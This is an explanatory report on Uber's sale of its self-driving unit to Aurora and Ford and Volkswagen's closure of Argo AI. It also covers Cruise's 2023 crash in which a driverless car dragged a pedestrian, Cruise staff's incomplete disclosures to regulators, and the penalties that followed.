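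Urmson valued the combined company at $10 billion, according to Global Corporate Venturing. Forty percent of that is $4 billion, which Tech Brew's *Uber Offloads Self-Driving and Flying Taxi Units* (2020) gave as the price of ATG, 45% below its 2019 valuation. But Uber's $400 million investment bought part of that 40%, so the $4 billion includes Uber's own cash. Aurora Innovation published separate share numbers for the ATG purchase and the cash investment. Uber paid $19.66 a share for its new stock, and the table values all the shares in the deal at that price.

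| Who received Aurora shares | Shares (million) | Value at $19.66 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota, Denso and SoftBank, for their ATG units | 50.9 | 1.00 |
| Uber, for its ATG units | 116.2 | 2.28 |
| ATG staff who moved, as share awards | 16.1 | 0.32 |
| **All shares given for ATG** | **183.1** | **3.60** |
| Uber, for $400 million in cash | 20.3 | 0.40 |
| **Total** | **203.5** | **4.00** |

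ATG's own price was therefore about $3.6 billion, and for that Aurora also got the $311 million in cash that ATG still held.

The first row shows the effect of the investors' protection. Toyota, Denso and SoftBank owned 13.4% of ATG by the end of 2020, a stake that would have been worth less than $500 million at a price of $3.6 billion. They received Aurora preferred shares with a stated value of $1 billion, the same amount they had invested. Uber bore nearly all of the fall in ATG's value since 2019.

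Even the $3.6 billion figure depends on a share price that nobody outside the deal had tested. Only Uber paid cash at that price, $19.66 a share, and a high price made both companies look better. In its accounts, Aurora kept $19.66 for the preferred shares. Ordinary shares had a weaker claim on the company's assets, and Aurora valued those it had given Uber at just under $8 each, using an outside valuation. On this basis, and excluding the staff awards, ATG cost $1.9 billion. Aurora assigned $546 million of that to technology still in development and $1.06 billion to goodwill, the part of a price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets. It attributed the goodwill, which was more than half of the book price, mainly to ATG's workforce.

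### Why the seller paid the buyer

Uber received no cash for ATG and paid $400 million to Aurora Innovation, the company that took it over. Uber also let ATG staff who moved to Aurora keep earning their Uber shares for another year if they stayed there. Aurora put the cost of those awards at about $147 million.

Aurora could hardly have taken on ATG without financial help. ATG had about 1,200 employees, twice as many as Aurora. Aurora's operating costs in 2020 were $218 million, and ATG had used $535 million in cash before counting Toyota's fees, which ended with the sale. Together they needed roughly $750 million a year. Aurora had $387 million at the end of 2020 and ATG brought another $311 million, which would have lasted them less than a year. Uber's $400 million extended that to about a year and a half.

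Uber's $400 million payment was less than ATG would have spent in another year, and Uber had no duty to fund Aurora afterwards. SoftBank now held Aurora shares instead of the ATG units that it could have made Uber buy back starting in 2026.

Uber ended up with about 137 million Aurora shares, so "paid to leave" is a misleading description of the whole exchange. The shares were worth $2.7 billion at the deal price, or about $1.3 billion at the values in Aurora's books. Uber had swapped a business it controlled and had to fund for a minority stake in one it neither controlled nor had to fund. It also kept a way to get driverless cars onto its network. Chapman and Hull reported that Aurora's vehicles were guaranteed to launch there, a firmer commitment than the word "collaborate" in Uber's own notice. Aurora planned to start with trucks, so passenger service would come later.

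The sale was a retreat from Kalanick's belief that Uber had to be among the first with its own driverless car or go out of business. Khosrowshahi bet that whoever built the cars would still need Uber's customers.

### The crash and the money as explanations

Uber announced the sale almost 33 months after the Tempe crash, and contemporary reports linked the two. Bloomberg News wrote that the death and the conviction of ATG's former chief, Anthony Levandowski, for stealing from Waymo had badly demoralized the division. Chapman and Hull listed the crash among ATG's troubles, along with Waymo's lawsuit and the industry's discovery that self-driving cars would take longer and cost more than expected.

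However, the timing makes the crash a poor explanation for Uber's decision to sell ATG. Toyota's $500 million investment and the $1 billion investment in ATG both came after the crash, from companies that knew about it in detail. ATG had more employees when it was sold than when the crash happened. By December 2020, its cars had been back on public roads for two years, and no regulator was telling Uber to give up ATG.

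Lack of cash and slow progress are a much better explanation for the sale than the death in Tempe. When Uber sold ATG, the unit had less than a year of money left and would soon have needed a new investor or a large sum from Uber, whose best business had lost half its bookings. Uber also gave up other costly projects in 2020. It disposed of Jump, its bicycle and scooter business, and in the same week as the ATG deal it agreed to hand Elevate, which had nothing to do with Tempe, to another start-up, Joby Aviation. On Uber's *Q4 2020 Earnings Call* (2021), Khosrowshahi presented the year's deals as a way to focus the company on rides and delivery, and said that the disposals and other savings had cut its annualized losses by more than $1 billion. He had reason to prefer this explanation to one about a death, but the accounts support it.

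The two explanations overlap because the Tempe crash was one cause of the slow progress. At its 2018 rate of spending, ATG would have spent about $340 million during the nine-month halt, including some money for flying taxis, and the restart was slow. ATG used the time for repairs, so not all of that money was wasted. Without the halt, though, it might have had a better car to show investors in 2020, and perhaps another round of funding. But the delays to the new software platform and the quarrels over strategy came later and have no obvious connection to the crash. The crash probably weakened ATG's case for more money, and Uber gave up the unit when ATG had to make that case again.

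## Ford and Volkswagen close Argo AI, 2016 to 2022

Uber found a buyer for ATG in 2020, although it had to invest $400 million in that company. Less than two years later, Ford could not find a buyer for Argo AI, the Pittsburgh developer it owned jointly with Volkswagen.

### From start-up to joint venture

Bryan Salesky, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, and Peter Rander, who had worked on Uber's, founded Argo in late 2016, according to Fortune (2022). Some accounts date the founding to 2017 because Ford first invested that year. Ford's *Form 10-Q* (2022), a quarterly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the 2017 investment as a commitment of $1 billion over five years. Ford controlled Argo at that stage and included Argo's costs in its own accounts.

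In July 2019, Volkswagen agreed to invest in Argo. It valued its contribution at $2.6 billion, but $1.6 billion of that was the value of Autonomous Intelligent Driving (AID), its self-driving subsidiary in Munich, which had more than 200 employees. Volkswagen also agreed to buy $500 million of Argo shares from Ford over three years. That money went to Ford, so adding up the announced sums overstates what Argo had to spend.

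| Contribution | Value ($ billion) | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Ford's cash | 1.0 | Argo |
| Volkswagen's cash | 1.0 | Argo |
| Volkswagen's AID subsidiary | 1.6 | Argo |
| Volkswagen's purchase of Argo shares | 0.5 | Ford |

Argo's share comes to $3.6 billion, including $2 billion in cash. This is probably the nearly $4 billion in cash and intellectual property that the Los Angeles Times reported in *Could the ‘Pittsburgh left’ help Argo AI win the self-driving car race?* (2021).

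Ford and Volkswagen held equal stakes in Argo and set aside some of the shares for its employees. After the deal closed in June 2020, Tim Stone, then Ford's finance chief, said the two carmakers together owned 80%, which makes about 40% each. Stone valued Argo at $7.5 billion, the Daily Herald reported. The figure of "more than $7 billion" in other accounts comes from the 2019 announcement. Ford and Volkswagen had negotiated both Argo's value and AID's price between themselves, and no outside buyer had tested either.

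Lyft, Uber's main American rival in ride-hailing, took a small stake in Argo in 2021. That July, Lyft, Ford and Argo announced that they would put self-driving Fords on Lyft's network, starting in Miami. They predicted a second robotaxi fleet in Austin in 2022, according to Fortune (2021). Volkswagen planned to use Argo's technology for a robotaxi service in Germany, but not before 2025.

### What Argo's cars could do in 2022

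By the spring of 2022, Argo had made more progress than ATG had when Uber sold it. It was developing its system in eight cities: Miami, Austin, Washington, Pittsburgh, Detroit, Palo Alto, Munich and Hamburg. Its test fleet consisted of Ford Escape hybrids and Volkswagen's electric ID. Buzz vans. On May 17, Argo AI (2022) announced that it had begun running cars without a safety driver in Miami and Austin during daytime business hours.

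These driverless cars were test vehicles and carried Argo's own employees. Claims Journal (2022) reported that commercial use would follow at an unspecified time. Argo also carried Lyft passengers and Walmart deliveries, but those cars still had safety drivers in both cities, according to KJRH (2022). Argo had therefore shown that its cars could drive themselves on some streets, but it still had to pay safety drivers for every service it offered customers.

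Salesky said that Argo was the first company to go driverless in two major American cities. The claim depends on the number of cities, since Waymo and Cruise were already running cars without drivers in San Francisco.

Argo's cars drove on difficult streets. On its Lyft trips in Miami Beach, they encountered pedestrians walking outside the designated areas on 95% of rides, cyclists on 95%, and construction on 67%. ATG's software had been badly prepared for such pedestrians in 2018. Argo did not publish, alongside these figures, how often its cars made mistakes or how often safety drivers had to take over, so the figures don't show how well the cars handled the traffic.

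Argo had also asked TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, to review its preparations for driverless operation. TÜV SÜD examined the hazard analysis and safety concept, then watched final tests on Argo's track in Pennsylvania. A year earlier, it had reviewed how Argo selected, trained and supervised its safety drivers, and found that Argo met the industry's recommended practices and in some cases exceeded them. Argo chose and presumably paid the reviewer, so these reviews were less independent than a regulator's inspection. But the earlier one did cover the supervision of safety drivers, which ATG had neglected before the Tempe crash.

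Argo's staff grew from about 500 when Volkswagen agreed to invest to more than 1,900 in May 2022 and more than 2,000 by July.

### Why Ford stopped paying

On October 26, 2022, Ford announced that Argo would wind down. When Ford first invested, it had planned to introduce Level 4 technology by 2021, according to Electrek (2022). In the summer of 2021, it still expected to start deploying robotaxis the following year. By October 2022, its finance chief, John Lawler, expected no profitable, scalable Level 4 business for at least five years. His estimate isn't directly comparable with the earlier dates, which were for a launch rather than a profitable business, but Ford had clearly become much less optimistic.

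Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, gave the fullest explanation of the closure on Ford's *Third Quarter 2022 Earnings Conference Call* (2022). He cited an estimate that the industry had invested more than $100 billion in Level 4 automation, and said nobody had defined a profitable business model at scale. Besides better software, he said, a robotaxi operator would have to pay for depots, detailed maps, a large fleet and a service that customers wanted to use. It would also need a second fleet with human drivers, because bad weather still stopped the automated cars.

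Ford preferred to spend the money on driver assistance, which it could sell to people who were already buying its cars. BlueCruise, its hands-free highway system, was on 83,000 vehicles and had covered more than 21 million miles. Ford wanted to develop it to Level 3, so that drivers could take their eyes off the road in some conditions. Farley planned to bring in several hundred Argo employees to help. Doug Field, who ran advanced technology at Ford, said that skilled people were scarcer than capital and that working on Level 3 was the best use of them.

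Farley also said, in a statement published by The Robot Report, that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off" and that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself. The next day, Lawler told investors in Ford's *Fireside Chat* (2022) that Ford was not walking away from Level 4. Ford was betting that it could buy the technology later from whoever got it working. Uber had made a similar bet when it sold ATG, but unlike Ford, it kept a stake in the developer.

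Farley said the plan for Argo had always included raising money on the public markets, which had become much harder by 2022. In the third quarter, Ford asked outside companies whether they wanted to buy Argo or parts of its technology. It also considered using parts of the technology in its own cars but concluded that integrating them would be prohibitively expensive. Ford then decided that Argo no longer had value as a continuing business.

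On the call, Farley said that the search for funding was one of about ten factors and that the biggest was Ford's growing confidence in its own engineers. A chief executive announcing a large loss has good reason to emphasize the new plan. In the quarterly report, Ford put much more weight on the extra capital and time that Level 4 needed and on Argo's failure to attract investors. The two accounts are compatible, but the report better explains why Ford closed Argo instead of just reducing its stake.

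### The $2.7 billion charge

Ford recorded a $2.7 billion impairment on Argo, although its net cash investment was only about $500 million. It had committed $1 billion and received $500 million from Volkswagen for shares. The impairment exceeded the cash investment because of how Ford accounted for the 2020 deal.

Once Volkswagen held an equal stake, Ford no longer controlled Argo and had to stop accounting for it as a subsidiary. Accounting rules then required Ford to record its remaining stake at estimated market value, which Ford put at $2.8 billion. Ford reported a pretax gain of $3.5 billion on the whole transaction, most of it an increase in the value on Ford's books, not cash. The gain turned a loss for the second quarter of 2020 into a profit of $1.1 billion.

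In 2022, Ford wrote down its stake in Argo to $64 million, which was mainly its share of the cash Argo would have left after meeting its obligations. If Ford still owned about 40%, the whole company was worth roughly $160 million, or about 2% of its value in 2020.

The charge was non-cash, meaning Ford paid nothing out, but it reduced Ford's reported earnings for the third quarter of 2022.

| Third quarter of 2022 | $ million |
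|---|---|
| Operating income | 504 |
| Interest on company debt | −321 |
| Other income | 1,318 |
| Share of affiliated companies' results, including the Argo impairment | −2,626 |
| **Loss before tax** | **−1,125** |
| Tax benefit | 195 |
| Losses attributable to outside shareholders in Ford's subsidiaries | 103 |
| **Ford's net loss** | **−827** |

Ford's $827 million loss resulted from writing down Argo. Without the impairment, Ford would have made a pretax profit of about $1.6 billion, and it generated $3.6 billion of free cash flow in the same quarter. The loss therefore did not show that Ford could no longer afford Argo.

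CBS News reported the $2.7 billion charge and said Ford was writing off a cash investment of about $500 million. Both figures measure the same failed investment, so adding them would count some of the loss twice.

The $500 million leaves out what Ford spent building the prototype cars and modifying them to carry Argo's equipment. Ford's Mobility division, which included this work and some unrelated projects, was losing about $1 billion a year. Lawler told investors that the loss would fall dramatically and that Ford would spend only part of the savings on driver assistance, so closing Argo saved Ford money in later years.

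### Volkswagen's reasons

Volkswagen said it would stop investing in Argo and consolidate its development partnerships. It did not argue, as Ford did, that Level 4 was too far off. For private cars, its software subsidiary Cariad would continue to work with Bosch and, in China, with Horizon Robotics. Oliver Blume, Volkswagen's chief executive, said that focus and speed mattered in developing new technology, and that the company wanted to offer customers the most powerful functions as early and cheaply as possible.

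Volkswagen's commercial vehicles division still planned to develop a driverless van, replacing Argo with a new partner it had not yet named, and to build prototypes of the ID. Buzz, according to Reuters' *Volkswagen no longer investing in self-driving startup Argo AI* (2022). Ford, by contrast, was postponing its entire driverless vehicle business.

Volkswagen's departure suggests that it saw a cheaper or quicker way to get the same kind of vehicle, which makes the departure weak evidence that Argo was working on an impossible problem. A supplier with other customers can spread its development costs among them, whereas Argo's two owners had to cover most of the company's costs themselves.

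### The weakness of two equal owners

By sharing Argo, Ford and Volkswagen each got access to a system intended for North America and Europe for half of what it would have cost alone. But the arrangement depended on both of them continuing to pay. If Argo had needed another $600 million a year, for example, each owner would have had to pay $300 million. If one had stopped, the other would have had to double its contribution, find a new partner or close the company.

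The remaining owner could have demanded a larger share of Argo in return, but that would have been attractive only if it still thought Argo was worth funding at the full cost. The system would also have lost half of its expected market, because the two carmakers were going to put it in their own vehicles. Any new investor would have noticed the same problem. By the time Ford was looking for buyers, Argo's two largest customers might both have been about to leave.

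By then, little bound either owner to Argo. Ford's five-year commitment from 2017 had ended, so any further payment required a new decision. Jim Hackett and Herbert Diess, the chief executives who had announced the partnership, had both left, and their successors, Farley and Blume, could abandon it without repudiating a deal they had made themselves.

Ford probably decided first. According to its quarterly report, it decided in the third quarter to shift spending, and the joint exit began in October. The two companies may well have been discussing an exit for some time before then.

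ATG had been less exposed to this problem. Uber paid for it alone until 2019 and still controlled it after Toyota, Denso and SoftBank bought a minority stake, so Uber could arrange a sale that suited it. Either of Argo's owners could make the company unworkable by leaving, because the other could not easily keep it going alone.

### Money without a crash

In its quarterly report, Ford attributed its decision to close Argo to cost, time, the failure to find investors and the better prospects of driver assistance. When an analyst on the earnings call asked what had changed, Farley talked about software profits, BlueCruise, public markets and the uncertain return on Level 4. Volkswagen talked about focus and cost. Neither owner's explanation mentioned a serious crash or a regulator's order.

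These are the companies' own accounts, and companies do not always disclose safety problems. But an order grounding the fleet would have been hard to hide, as it was for ATG in Arizona. Argo had also extended its testing to cars without drivers only five months before it closed. Argo most likely closed because its owners would no longer fund it and nobody else would. A lack of funding alone can close a self-driving company, even one with 2,000 employees and cars that can drive without anyone at the wheel.

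Argo closed during a funding slump. Shares in Aurora had fallen by about 80% in 2022, and Intel had just listed Mobileye, its driving-technology company, at less than half of the $50 billion it had reportedly hoped for within the previous year. Argo had also planned to go public, and in a better market it might have raised enough from outside shareholders to continue after Ford and Volkswagen lost interest. With a higher share price, Aurora might also have been able to offer Argo the kind of share deal it had made with Uber.

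The slump explains why Argo lacked outside money better than it explains why its owners closed it. Ford ended the quarter with $32 billion in cash, and Lawler told analysts that the company was "not capital constrained". Reuters reporters Lienert and White (2022) described competing pressure from the rising cost of electric vehicles, to which Ford had committed $50 billion, but Ford could still have paid for Argo for several more years.

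GM faced the same market but was increasing its investment in Cruise, which it expected to bring in $1 billion of revenue in 2025. Ford could also have waited for the market to recover, but it would have had to keep funding Argo for a business it no longer expected to be profitable before late 2027.

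## Cruise's pedestrian-dragging crash, lost permits and penalties

When Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in October 2022, Cruise had been charging passengers for driverless rides in San Francisco for four months. Cruise started there in 2013, and GM bought it in 2016. Press reports put the price at about $1 billion, but GM recorded $581 million in its accounts, probably because the higher figure included later payments that depended on staff staying. Honda, SoftBank's Vision Fund and Microsoft later bought minority stakes. After the 2023 crash, GM still owned about 79% of Cruise's holding company, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report, which Cruise filed with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024).

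### Permission to run all day

Cruise began offering driverless rides in September 2021. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) let it charge for them only on selected streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. In December 2022, Cruise asked to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, at any hour and at speeds up to 35 mph.

The city's transportation agencies and its disability office objected. In the last seven months of 2022, 911 callers had reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, most of them Cruise's. Cruise cars had also held up buses and light rail, obstructed a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency and driven over a fire hose. The city wanted the CPUC to expand the service in steps, keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and let the public see performance data first.

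Cruise answered that the cars' technical performance was a matter for the DMV and that the city could enforce its own traffic rules. It also had 39 letters of support from organizations of blind people, business groups and others. In the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), staff declined to treat the city's objection as a formal protest because it relied on policy arguments and would have reopened rules the commission had already settled. They mainly checked whether Cruise's passenger safety plan was complete and reasonable, which had little to do with the city's complaint about the effects on people outside the car.

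The CPUC approved the expansion on August 10, 2023, and authorized Waymo to operate in San Francisco the same month, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. A week after the August 10 approval, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the car's passenger was hurt. The DMV then persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

### The crash on October 2, 2023

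Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause of the crash, and published Exponent's analysis with many passages blacked out. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's timings with Quinn Emanuel's account. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote it without outside funding.

At 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light at 5th and Market Streets, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. The light turned green and both cars pulled away. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

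The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking. She tumbled over its hood and roof and fell into the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan's driver fled, and police later judged that driver most at fault.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Cruise car's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 |
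| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering | 19.1 |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The pullover maneuver begins | Rising to as much as 7.7 |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel readings trigger a stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | 0 |

The car's left front wheel ran over her a quarter of a second after the impact. The car dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Firefighters used heavy rescue tools to lift it off her.

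### Whether the car could have avoided her

The software tracked the woman and the Nissan accurately until they collided. Almost two seconds before the collision, it was predicting that their paths would cross. But it did not account for the possibility that they would hit each other, so the prediction did not cause it to slow down. After the collision it tracked her only intermittently. It finally braked in response to an unidentified object in the road ahead.

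Koopman also criticizes how the car drove before anyone was hurt. It sped up by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds that the woman was walking across its lane, because it correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. But California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other care, and a slower car would have had more time to react to what happened next.

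Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman, citing a later page of Exponent's own analysis, writes that the car would have avoided her completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. A rough calculation favors Koopman. At that moment the car was traveling at 8.2 meters per second and was about 6.6 meters from the point of impact. With hard braking of 8 m/s², slightly less than police measured for Uber's Volvo in Tempe, its stopping distance was:

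8.2² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 4.2 meters

That left 2.4 meters, which the car would cover in about 0.3 seconds. So it could have stopped in time, but only if the software and brakes had responded almost at once, which few human drivers could have done.

When the Nissan hit the woman, the car had much more room, as it was about 23 meters from the later point of impact and traveling at 7.9 meters per second. If it had waited a full second and then braked at a moderate 5 m/s², it would have stopped in about 14 meters. Exponent's conclusion is hard to reconcile with these figures, unless it allowed for a much slower reaction. Exponent did expect that a human driver would probably have hit her too, because of surprise, glare or the pillar beside the windshield.

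### Why the car drove on

Exponent and Koopman agree about the second half of the crash, when the Cruise car waited a twentieth of a second before driving on. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

The car used the positions it had tracked just before the impact to work out where it had been hit. By then the woman was lying so close to the front that the car's body hid her from its lidar, except for one raised leg bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

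That mistake determined what the car did next. It was designed to make an emergency stop and stay put after a frontal collision, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so it started driving to find another place to stop.

In Tempe, ATG's software had misjudged Herzberg's path partly because it kept reclassifying her. In this part of the Cruise crash, the software got the pedestrian's position wrong. Exponent found that her classification did not matter, because the software responded to a collision with any object other than a vehicle as if the car had hit a pedestrian.

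A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. About two seconds into the pullover maneuver, a front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. Two seconds later, the car detected that its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. It stopped because of this mismatch, still without recognizing that anyone was underneath. It could otherwise have kept driving for up to 100 feet to find a place to stop.

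Cruise's remote staff in Arizona could have helped, but the car was already moving when they connected to it, within five seconds of the impact. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them after hitting anything that might be a person. He suspects that Cruise designed its cars to clear the road quickly because stranded robotaxis had drawn so much criticism. If so, Cruise reduced a common nuisance but increased the risk of a rare and much more serious harm.

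Koopman also thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. A safety driver could have prevented the dragging and might have slowed the car before the first impact. This protection depends on the driver paying attention, as Uber's crash in Tempe showed.

### What Cruise knew the next morning

Cruise had poor information at first, partly because it did not ask the contractors who knew more. One remote contractor had heard bumps and seen the woman on the hood, and another had seen the car pulling over. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. Cruise initially labeled the crash a minor collision, and Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew that night about the dragging.

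At 12:53 a.m. Cruise issued a press statement about the Nissan's role. Early news reports had blamed the Cruise car and left the Nissan out, and senior staff were preoccupied with correcting them. Cruise also told reporters that its car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman.

At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted that the car had driven on for one or two car lengths. When asked whether the woman had been underneath, he replied that he believed so. More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6 a.m., where staff discussed the dragging. At 6:28 a.m. employees received a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the entire dragging.

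Cruise's senior leaders met 15 minutes later and decided not to correct the press statement or give reporters the full video. Well into the afternoon, staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately and showing them a clip that ended at the impact. The public learned about the dragging on October 6, when Forbes quoted the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors.

Officials received a more complete account than reporters did, though not in every meeting. For its October 3 briefings, Cruise planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. Wood played the video from home over a bad internet connection.

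| Agency | What officials saw on October 3 | Whether anyone discussed the dragging | When Cruise sent the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Video with connection problems | No | No request for more information |
| NHTSA | Video that froze and blacked out | No | Same day |
| DMV and Highway Patrol | Disputed | No | October 13 (to the DMV) |
| CPUC | Nothing; a phone call | No | October 19 |
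| City transportation, police and fire officials | Full video, several times | Yes, after officials asked | Shown in the meeting |

Only the last meeting went as Cruise had planned. The officials saw the car start moving again and asked whether the woman was underneath, and Cruise's staff confirmed that she was. Two Cruise employees in that meeting were also seeing the video for the first time, and one was shocked that the car had moved again.

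By then Cruise's staff had good reason to suspect that NHTSA had missed the dragging. In the preparatory meeting, deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick had called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". Afterwards a Cruise lawyer told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again and that NHTSA would probably have questions once it received the complete version. Cruise sent NHTSA the video at 1:40 p.m. without pointing out the dragging, and an hour later it filed a written crash report that didn't mention it.

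Cruise also kept its cars running. Its engineers asked that afternoon whether to ground the fleet until they could fix the fault. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against it. They pointed to the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". By the company's count, it was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. But that record didn't show that the fault was confined to one car, and Cruise later recalled all 950 of its driving systems because of the fault.

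### The inquiry's finding on intent

Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel the day after the DMV suspended its permits. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. But it found that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees intended to mislead regulators.

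The best support for this finding is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it clearly to city officials, who could easily have talked to the DMV. Sharing the video with them made the dragging hard to keep secret. Quinn Emanuel also thought it implausible that Cruise would hide something from one agency while sending it to another.

The evidence about the DMV meeting is weaker. DMV officials did not believe they had seen the full video. All but one of the Cruise employees who attended thought Wood had played it, and an examination of his computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel concluded that he had probably played it or tried to, but it had interviewed only Cruise's side.

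Some staff were also glad that the DMV had not noticed. One interviewee recalled a colleague who had been in the meeting saying that they were "kind of lucky they didn't ask". Quinn Emanuel reasoned that relief afterwards does not prove a plan to deceive. That is fair, but employees without a plan can still choose to keep quiet when they realize that a regulator has missed something. The evidence that Cruise employees did this is fairly strong, even though there is little evidence of a plan.

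Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and GM. The firm quoted Cruise's internal messages at length but none of GM's. It reported that Cruise finally described the dragging in a crash report after GM urged it to, but the firm did not say who at GM was involved or what they had said. Smith also objected to the heavy redactions in Exponent's analysis, which hid even the number of cameras on the car.

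His criticism applies more to the inquiry's omissions than to its findings. Quinn Emanuel published messages that were very damaging to its client, and much of the case against Cruise comes from them. But outsiders can learn almost nothing from them about how GM, Cruise's majority owner, handled the crash.

Smith thought the clearest wrong was Cruise's treatment of the public. He argued that its failure to correct its statement had at some point become intentional. The record supports him, since Cruise's leaders discussed a correction after learning about the dragging and decided against it. Aaron McLear, the head of communications, wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Smith was equally critical of the Nissan's driver, and worried that people were reducing the event to a driverless car dragging a pedestrian.

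### The DMV's two grounds

On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

In the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), which covers the deployment permit, the department gave two separate grounds:

- **Unsafe vehicles.** The car had moved with a person underneath it, which increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some. The DMV inferred that Cruise's other cars might also respond badly to a collision with a pedestrian.
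- **Misrepresentation.** Cruise had not disclosed the pullover maneuver on October 3. The DMV wrote that the footage it saw had ended at the first stop and that it had learned about the later movement from another agency. It argued that the omission had hindered its assessment of the cars' safety and put the public at risk.

The DMV could have relied on the first ground even if Cruise had explained everything on October 3. The second ground did not depend on which video Wood had played, because nobody from Cruise had told the DMV that the car had dragged the woman. The DMV gave similar reasons for suspending the testing permit.

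It is harder to tell which ground mattered more. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", and Koopman thinks Cruise's failure to disclose was arguably the main reason it had to shut down. The timing fits their view. The DMV had the full video by October 13 but let Cruise operate for another 11 days. At a meeting on October 16, a DMV official accused Cruise of misleading the department. A political consultant working for Cruise heard from the governor's office that DMV staff were furious.

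Jeff Bleich, Cruise's chief legal officer, understood the order differently. He told West that the DMV's main concern was that the car had not distinguished between a person and another object underneath it, and that the failure to emphasize the second movement was secondary. The DMV may also have needed those 11 days to study the video and prepare its case.

The two grounds for the suspension probably reinforced each other. Any milder restriction still had to be voluntary, as in August, and a voluntary arrangement works only if the regulator trusts the company's reports. On the morning of the suspension, Vogt asked the DMV's director for another way to resolve the dispute, but Cruise had already lost the DMV's trust.

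Cruise had five days to request a hearing, but a request would not have delayed the suspension. To get its permits back, it had to show that it had corrected the faults and explain why it had not initially shared complete data. San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) welcomed the suspension and repeated the city's request that the CPUC reverse its August approval.

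California's order took Cruise's driverless cars off the road only in that state. A few days later, Cruise decided to stop driverless service in Arizona and Texas too. It then paused all its other driving, including tests with safety drivers and cars driven by people, as Cruise stated when it published the inquiry.

### The recall and the crash reports

On November 2, Cruise recalled the driving systems in 950 cars. It said the defect was that the software could make a car pull over after some collisions when it should stay still. Cruise had written an update that would have kept the car still in the October 2 crash, and it promised to install the update before restarting driverless service.

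The recall dealt with the dragging but not with the software's failure to consider that a car in the next lane might hit a pedestrian, which Exponent had found to be a contributing factor in the first impact. Cruise had already parked the driverless fleet, so the recall took few if any cars off the road.

NHTSA's larger complaint was about Cruise's written reports. The agency's Standing General Order required a description of events before, during and after a crash. A Cruise paralegal, who told investigators he did not know about the dragging, wrote the first report. Fenrick, who knew about it, and the communications director approved a draft that omitted the dragging. The paralegal filed the ten-day report on October 11 without anyone else reviewing it and stated that there were no updates. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on November 3, a month after the crash.

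In NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million for the two incomplete reports. It also had to report regularly to the agency for two years, which NHTSA could extend to three, on its mileage, software changes, traffic violations and safety measures. Cruise had reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them.

### What the penalties came to

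The CPUC ordered Cruise in December 2023 to show why it should not be punished for withholding information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered $75,000. A CPUC judge asked why it should not pay at least $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had kept the full details from the commission. Cruise raised its offer to that amount, the maximum under the rule, and the commission approved the settlement in June 2024, Claims Journal reported. The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024).

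Federal prosecutors also charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation of the crash. In November 2024 Cruise admitted the charge and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Under the deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors would hold back the case as long as Cruise met its conditions. For three years the company had to cooperate with investigators, run a safety compliance program and report on it annually.

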